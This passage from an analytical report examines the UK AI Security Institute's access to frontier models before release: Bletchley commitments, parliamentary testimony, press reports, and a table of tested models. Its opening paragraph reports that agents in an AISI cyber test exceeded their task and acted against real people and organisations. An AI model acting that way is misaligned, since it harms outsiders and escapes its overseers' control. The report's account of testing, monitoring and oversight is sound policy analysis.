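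The work on autonomous systems changed most in 2026. In December 2025, ministers said in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that no model in AISI's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations. Its staff had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and added live monitoring. AISI had resumed most testing by the start of October.

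The Institute also paid for research into making AI systems behave as people intend. According to AISI, its Alignment Project had backed 60 projects by February 2026, and total funding had reached £27 million. This work is closer to the hub Hogarth had described, and it is still needed. At the end of November 2026, AISI said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

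## Access to models before release: claims, testimony and the later record

In *Third progress report*, Hogarth (2024) wrote that AISI had "started pre-deployment testing on models from leading AI companies". He did not name the companies or models, or say how much access his testers had, what they had found, or whether any developer had changed a model as a result. His statement could describe either a few days of testing one chatbot or a full programme across several companies.

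The testing had probably begun only recently. On 13 December 2023 Donelan told MPs that AISI had not evaluated the next generation of models because they were "not ready to be evaluated yet", according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). If she and Hogarth meant the same models, AISI started testing them within the next eight weeks.

### What the companies had promised

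Sunak announced the first promises on 12 June 2023, saying in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. A company could have kept a promise of priority access by giving officials generous use of a model it had already released. A week later, The Next Web reported in *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) that it was still unclear what the companies had agreed to share.

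Sunak (2023) was more specific about timing in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, given at Bletchley in November. He announced that governments and companies had reached a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen the "privileged access" Britain already had.

The published text is weaker than the speech. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is the chair's statement of what political and company leaders agreed in a closed session. They "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models, and acknowledged that testing should happen before and after deployment. The statement does not commit any company to hand over a particular model, or specify how long testers would have or what kind of access they would get.

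The statement also gives governments a role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries". Most of the companies were American, so on this wording the United States had a better claim to test their models than Britain. The statement also protects the right of other governments to guard their own citizens against critical risks, which gave Britain some basis for asking to test them.

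The number of companies is uncertain. Hogarth counted nine, but the statement lists ten names, including both Google and Google DeepMind. Counting those two as one company gives nine, and so does leaving out Elon Musk's xAI, as Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* does in its list.

Ministers described the agreement to Parliament in firmer language. One told the Commons on 9 November that the government had secured "Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models", according to *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. In a written statement the same day, technology minister Paul Scully said that companies had agreed to "support the next iteration of their models to undergo appropriate independent evaluation and testing", and welcomed their "commitments" to let AISI test models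 before deployment (Scully, 2023).

Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, gave the fullest account in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's earlier *Oral evidence* (8 November 2023). He told MPs that nine companies had agreed to work with governments on tests for "the most extreme risks" before releasing their next models. He said companies should not do this alone because they lacked governments' knowledge of the worst cyber and biological threats, and because competition was making it harder for them to delay releases. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no significant rival, and Clifford doubted it could take that long again. The same pressure would make companies reluctant to give AISI much time.

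Clifford also said that testers should get a model in at least the form the public would get. Testing through a chatbot would be enough if the company planned to offer only a chatbot, but if it planned to let users retrain the model on their own data, AISI should test it that way too. An open-source model, which anyone can download and alter, would need tests on the full model. He said there was agreement on this principle, and that AISI's existing agreements with companies gave it "logging-free access", so that developers would not use its questions in future models. This matters because a question about a weapon can itself contain sensitive information. Hogarth did not say in February whether the tests then under way met Clifford's standard.

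One can reasonably argue that no company ever clearly promised to submit every new model. The strong descriptions of the agreement all come from the government, and the published statement does not fully support them. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic praised the new Institute, but neither mentioned giving it access to unreleased models. On the day of the announcement, UKTN (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

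On the other hand, Clifford and Scully gave similar accounts within a week of the session, and they probably did not both invent the companies' part in it. Most plausibly, company leaders agreed in general terms to cooperate before release and left the details for later. A company that then withheld a model would have violated the spirit of the agreement, but it would be hard to identify a specific commitment it had broken.

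### Competing accounts in early 2024

Within days of Hogarth's report, the Financial Times reported that the companies were impatient with AISI. Its unnamed sources said the companies wanted faster tests, and wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if AISI found a fault. The sources also pointed out that the companies had no legal duty to change or delay a product because of AISI's findings. Gale (2024) summarised the story for China Daily in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*.

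A government spokesperson replied that testing was "already under way, working closely with developers". The spokesperson said AISI would share findings "as appropriate" and the government would expect developers to deal with any risks before launch. The spokesperson gave no timetable, and offered only this expectation in answer to the question about consequences.

As a rebuttal, Gale also quoted a LinkedIn post in which Hogarth wrote that companies had agreed to testing before release and that AISI was "putting that into practice". The post added no evidence, as the same words appear in his progress report, which he may have been sharing.

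The Financial Times story also reported that AISI had access to unreleased models such as Google's Gemini Ultra, according to a short summary, The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*. If this is right, Gemini Ultra is a good candidate for one of the models Hogarth had in mind.

In February, Hogarth had written of "models" and "companies" in the plural. The government's next claim was narrower. In the March 2024 Budget, the Chancellor announced that AISI had tested one frontier model before its release. Hogarth repeated this in AISI's fourth progress report in May, and added that leading companies had shown "real engagement" with pre-deployment testing. AISI may have started work on several models and finished with only one, or Hogarth may have used the plural loosely. He promised to share more "in due course".

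In April, Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the Commons science committee, asked Donelan whether AISI had received access to the models that companies were about to release, and whether developers had made the changes AISI wanted. Donelan replied that AISI was the first institute in the world to test models both before and after deployment, as Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024) records. She would not name the models because the information was "highly commercially sensitive". She said the government expected "relevant action" where AISI found risks, but did not say whether any developer had made a change.

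Two days later Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only company to have given AISI access before release, to a Gemini model. OpenAI and Meta were close to releasing new models and had not given access, according to four unnamed people. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without letting AISI test them first.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", although Anthropic was working with AISI on how to do it. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, objected to companies "jumping through hoops" in every country and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Neither man denied that his company had made an agreement at Bletchley, though both had an obvious opportunity to do so.

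The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, repeated Politico's findings in its newsletter, saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all failed to share their models before deployment. It concluded that AI companies "should not be trusted" to keep safety promises that conflict with their business interests. It also reported concerns from inside the companies that testing could expose trade secrets and delay releases. Readers questioned whether the companies had made a commitment at all, and one suspected that the "agreement" was only the chair's statement. The Center conceded that the companies might not have broken any written promise, and revised the newsletter's opening paragraph to describe the evidence more carefully.

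### The committee's request and the government's answer

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* on 28 May 2024, after Sunak had called a general election. The committee praised AISI's staff and judged that the Institute had played "a decisive role" in shaping Britain's approach to regulating AI. But it said the reported difficulty in getting access to unreleased models would be "a major concern" if the reports were accurate. It thought that releasing models without the promised tests would undermine AISI's mission and make it harder to win public trust.

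The committee's footnotes show that it took its account of who had given access from Politico. Neither its report nor the Center for AI Safety's newsletter is independent confirmation, because both rely on the same Politico story, which relied partly on anonymous sources. The MPs were open about relying on it and kept their criticism conditional. They even wrote of the "reported agreement" at Bletchley, although ministers had been describing it to them for months.

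They asked the government to settle the matter by publishing:

- which models AISI had tested before release, how it had tested them and what it had found
- what changes developers had made, and whether any had refused to make changes
- which models AISI had been unable to get, and why, with the names of any companies that had refused.

This would have supplied almost everything missing from Hogarth's announcement. It would also have helped to distinguish companies' refusals from models AISI had not asked to test, since AISI did not have the capacity to test every model. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reports that DSIT did not respond when the magazine asked whether AISI had tested all the models that companies had agreed to provide.

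The Labour government that took office in July 2024 responded to the committee, which published the response on 10 January 2025 as *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). According to the law firm Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, ministers said that they were still working to secure agreements with developers on access before and after deployment. They also promised to establish AISI by Act of Parliament and to consult on "binding requirements" for the few companies building the most powerful systems. Neither Wiggin's summary nor SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) mentions a list of models tested or refused.

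Clifford spoke of agreements with companies in November 2023, but 14 months later the government still said it was trying to secure access. The early agreements may have covered only some companies, or only models already on the market.

### Access since late 2024

By the time of that answer, AISI had begun to name some models itself. Britain and the United States had agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, as the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* sets out. Joint tests partly addressed Clegg's objection to dealing with each country separately. In November 2024 the two institutes published results from a joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. In December they did the same for OpenAI's o1. Politico had listed both Anthropic and OpenAI as holding back in April, but both were cooperating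 by the end of the year.

These tests are much better evidence than anything available in February, because readers could see which model the institutes had tested, in which areas and with what results. The tests show that pre-deployment testing worked in late 2024, but not how much of it had happened when Hogarth first announced it.

Politico had credited only Google DeepMind with giving access. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released in March. The commitments, which 16 developers had made around the Seoul summit, included being suitably open with outsiders about safety. The signatories complained that Google had published safety information late and had been unclear about who had tested the model. The company replied that it was meeting its commitments and that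 AISI was among the model's outside testers, but this did not establish whether AISI had tested the model before its release.

The public record on individual models remains patchy:

| Model | Developer | Did AISI have access before release? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Google DeepMind | Reportedly yes | Press reports, early 2024 |
| Claude 3 | Anthropic | Reportedly no | Politico, April 2024 |
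| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic | Yes | Joint results, November 2024 |
| o1 | OpenAI | Yes | Joint results, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | Unclear | Open letter and company reply, 2025 |
| Gemini 3 | Google DeepMind | Yes, according to an MP | Parliamentary question, January 2026 |
| Mythos | Anthropic | Yes, while closed to the public | Press report and AISI's findings, 2026 |

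In October 2025 the technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that AISI had tested over 30 models since November 2023 (Narayan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). He did not say how many it had tested before release, so the figure does not measure how often companies kept the Bletchley promise.

In another answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies whose models AISI had tested, and said that AISI's findings "lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment". This is the government's clearest reply to Greg Clark's question about whether testing changed anything. The minister gave no example, figure or model name, so an outsider would have to take the claim on trust.

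An MP raised the issue again in January 2026, noting that Google DeepMind had given AISI access to Gemini 3 before deployment and asking whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same for their latest models. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it was testing or had access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that AISI aimed to publish results where it could. Some secrecy is justified, since news that AISI has an unreleased model could reveal a company's plans. That reason is much weaker once the model has been released, and the MP had asked only about released models.

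The strongest sign of AISI's standing was its access to Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026. Anthropic announced the model but kept it from the public, because it feared that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The New York Times reported that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive access for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. Anthropic gave this access voluntarily, two years after it had released Claude 3 without an AISI test.

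### Whether access has a legal basis

The Conservative government defended the voluntary approach mainly on grounds of speed. Donelan told the committee in December 2023 that a law took about a year to pass, while companies would release their next models within six months. She also feared that rushed rules would discourage innovation. The argument about speed is weaker three years later, but it was fair at the time, since voluntary agreements gave AISI some access in 2024, before a new law would probably have taken effect.

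On the day of the Bletchley agreement, Labour, then in opposition, promised to go further and require companies to submit new models for independent safety tests before release, according to UKTN. In government, its ministers moved away from that position. When asked whether the government would make such testing mandatory, Feryal Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied in July 2025 that it would bring forward AI legislation. In October another MP asked for an assessment of how mandatory testing would affect public safety. Narayan replied by describing AISI's "voluntary collaboration" with developers and did not mention legislation.

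On 20 May 2026 an MP told the Commons that voluntary commitments through AISI were not enough, and asked when enforceable standards would follow. According to Westminster Brief, the minister began his reply by pointing to existing regulations. The government's legislative programme that month contained no AI bill, and in November AISI still had no power to require access to a model.

Putting AISI on a statutory footing could have protected it from abolition by a later minister and still left companies free to refuse it a model. In January 2025 ministers described the purpose of the change as strengthening AISI's role in "voluntary collaboration" with developers. To make the Bletchley promise binding, Parliament would have to write it into law and decide which models it covered and how long before release companies had to hand them over.
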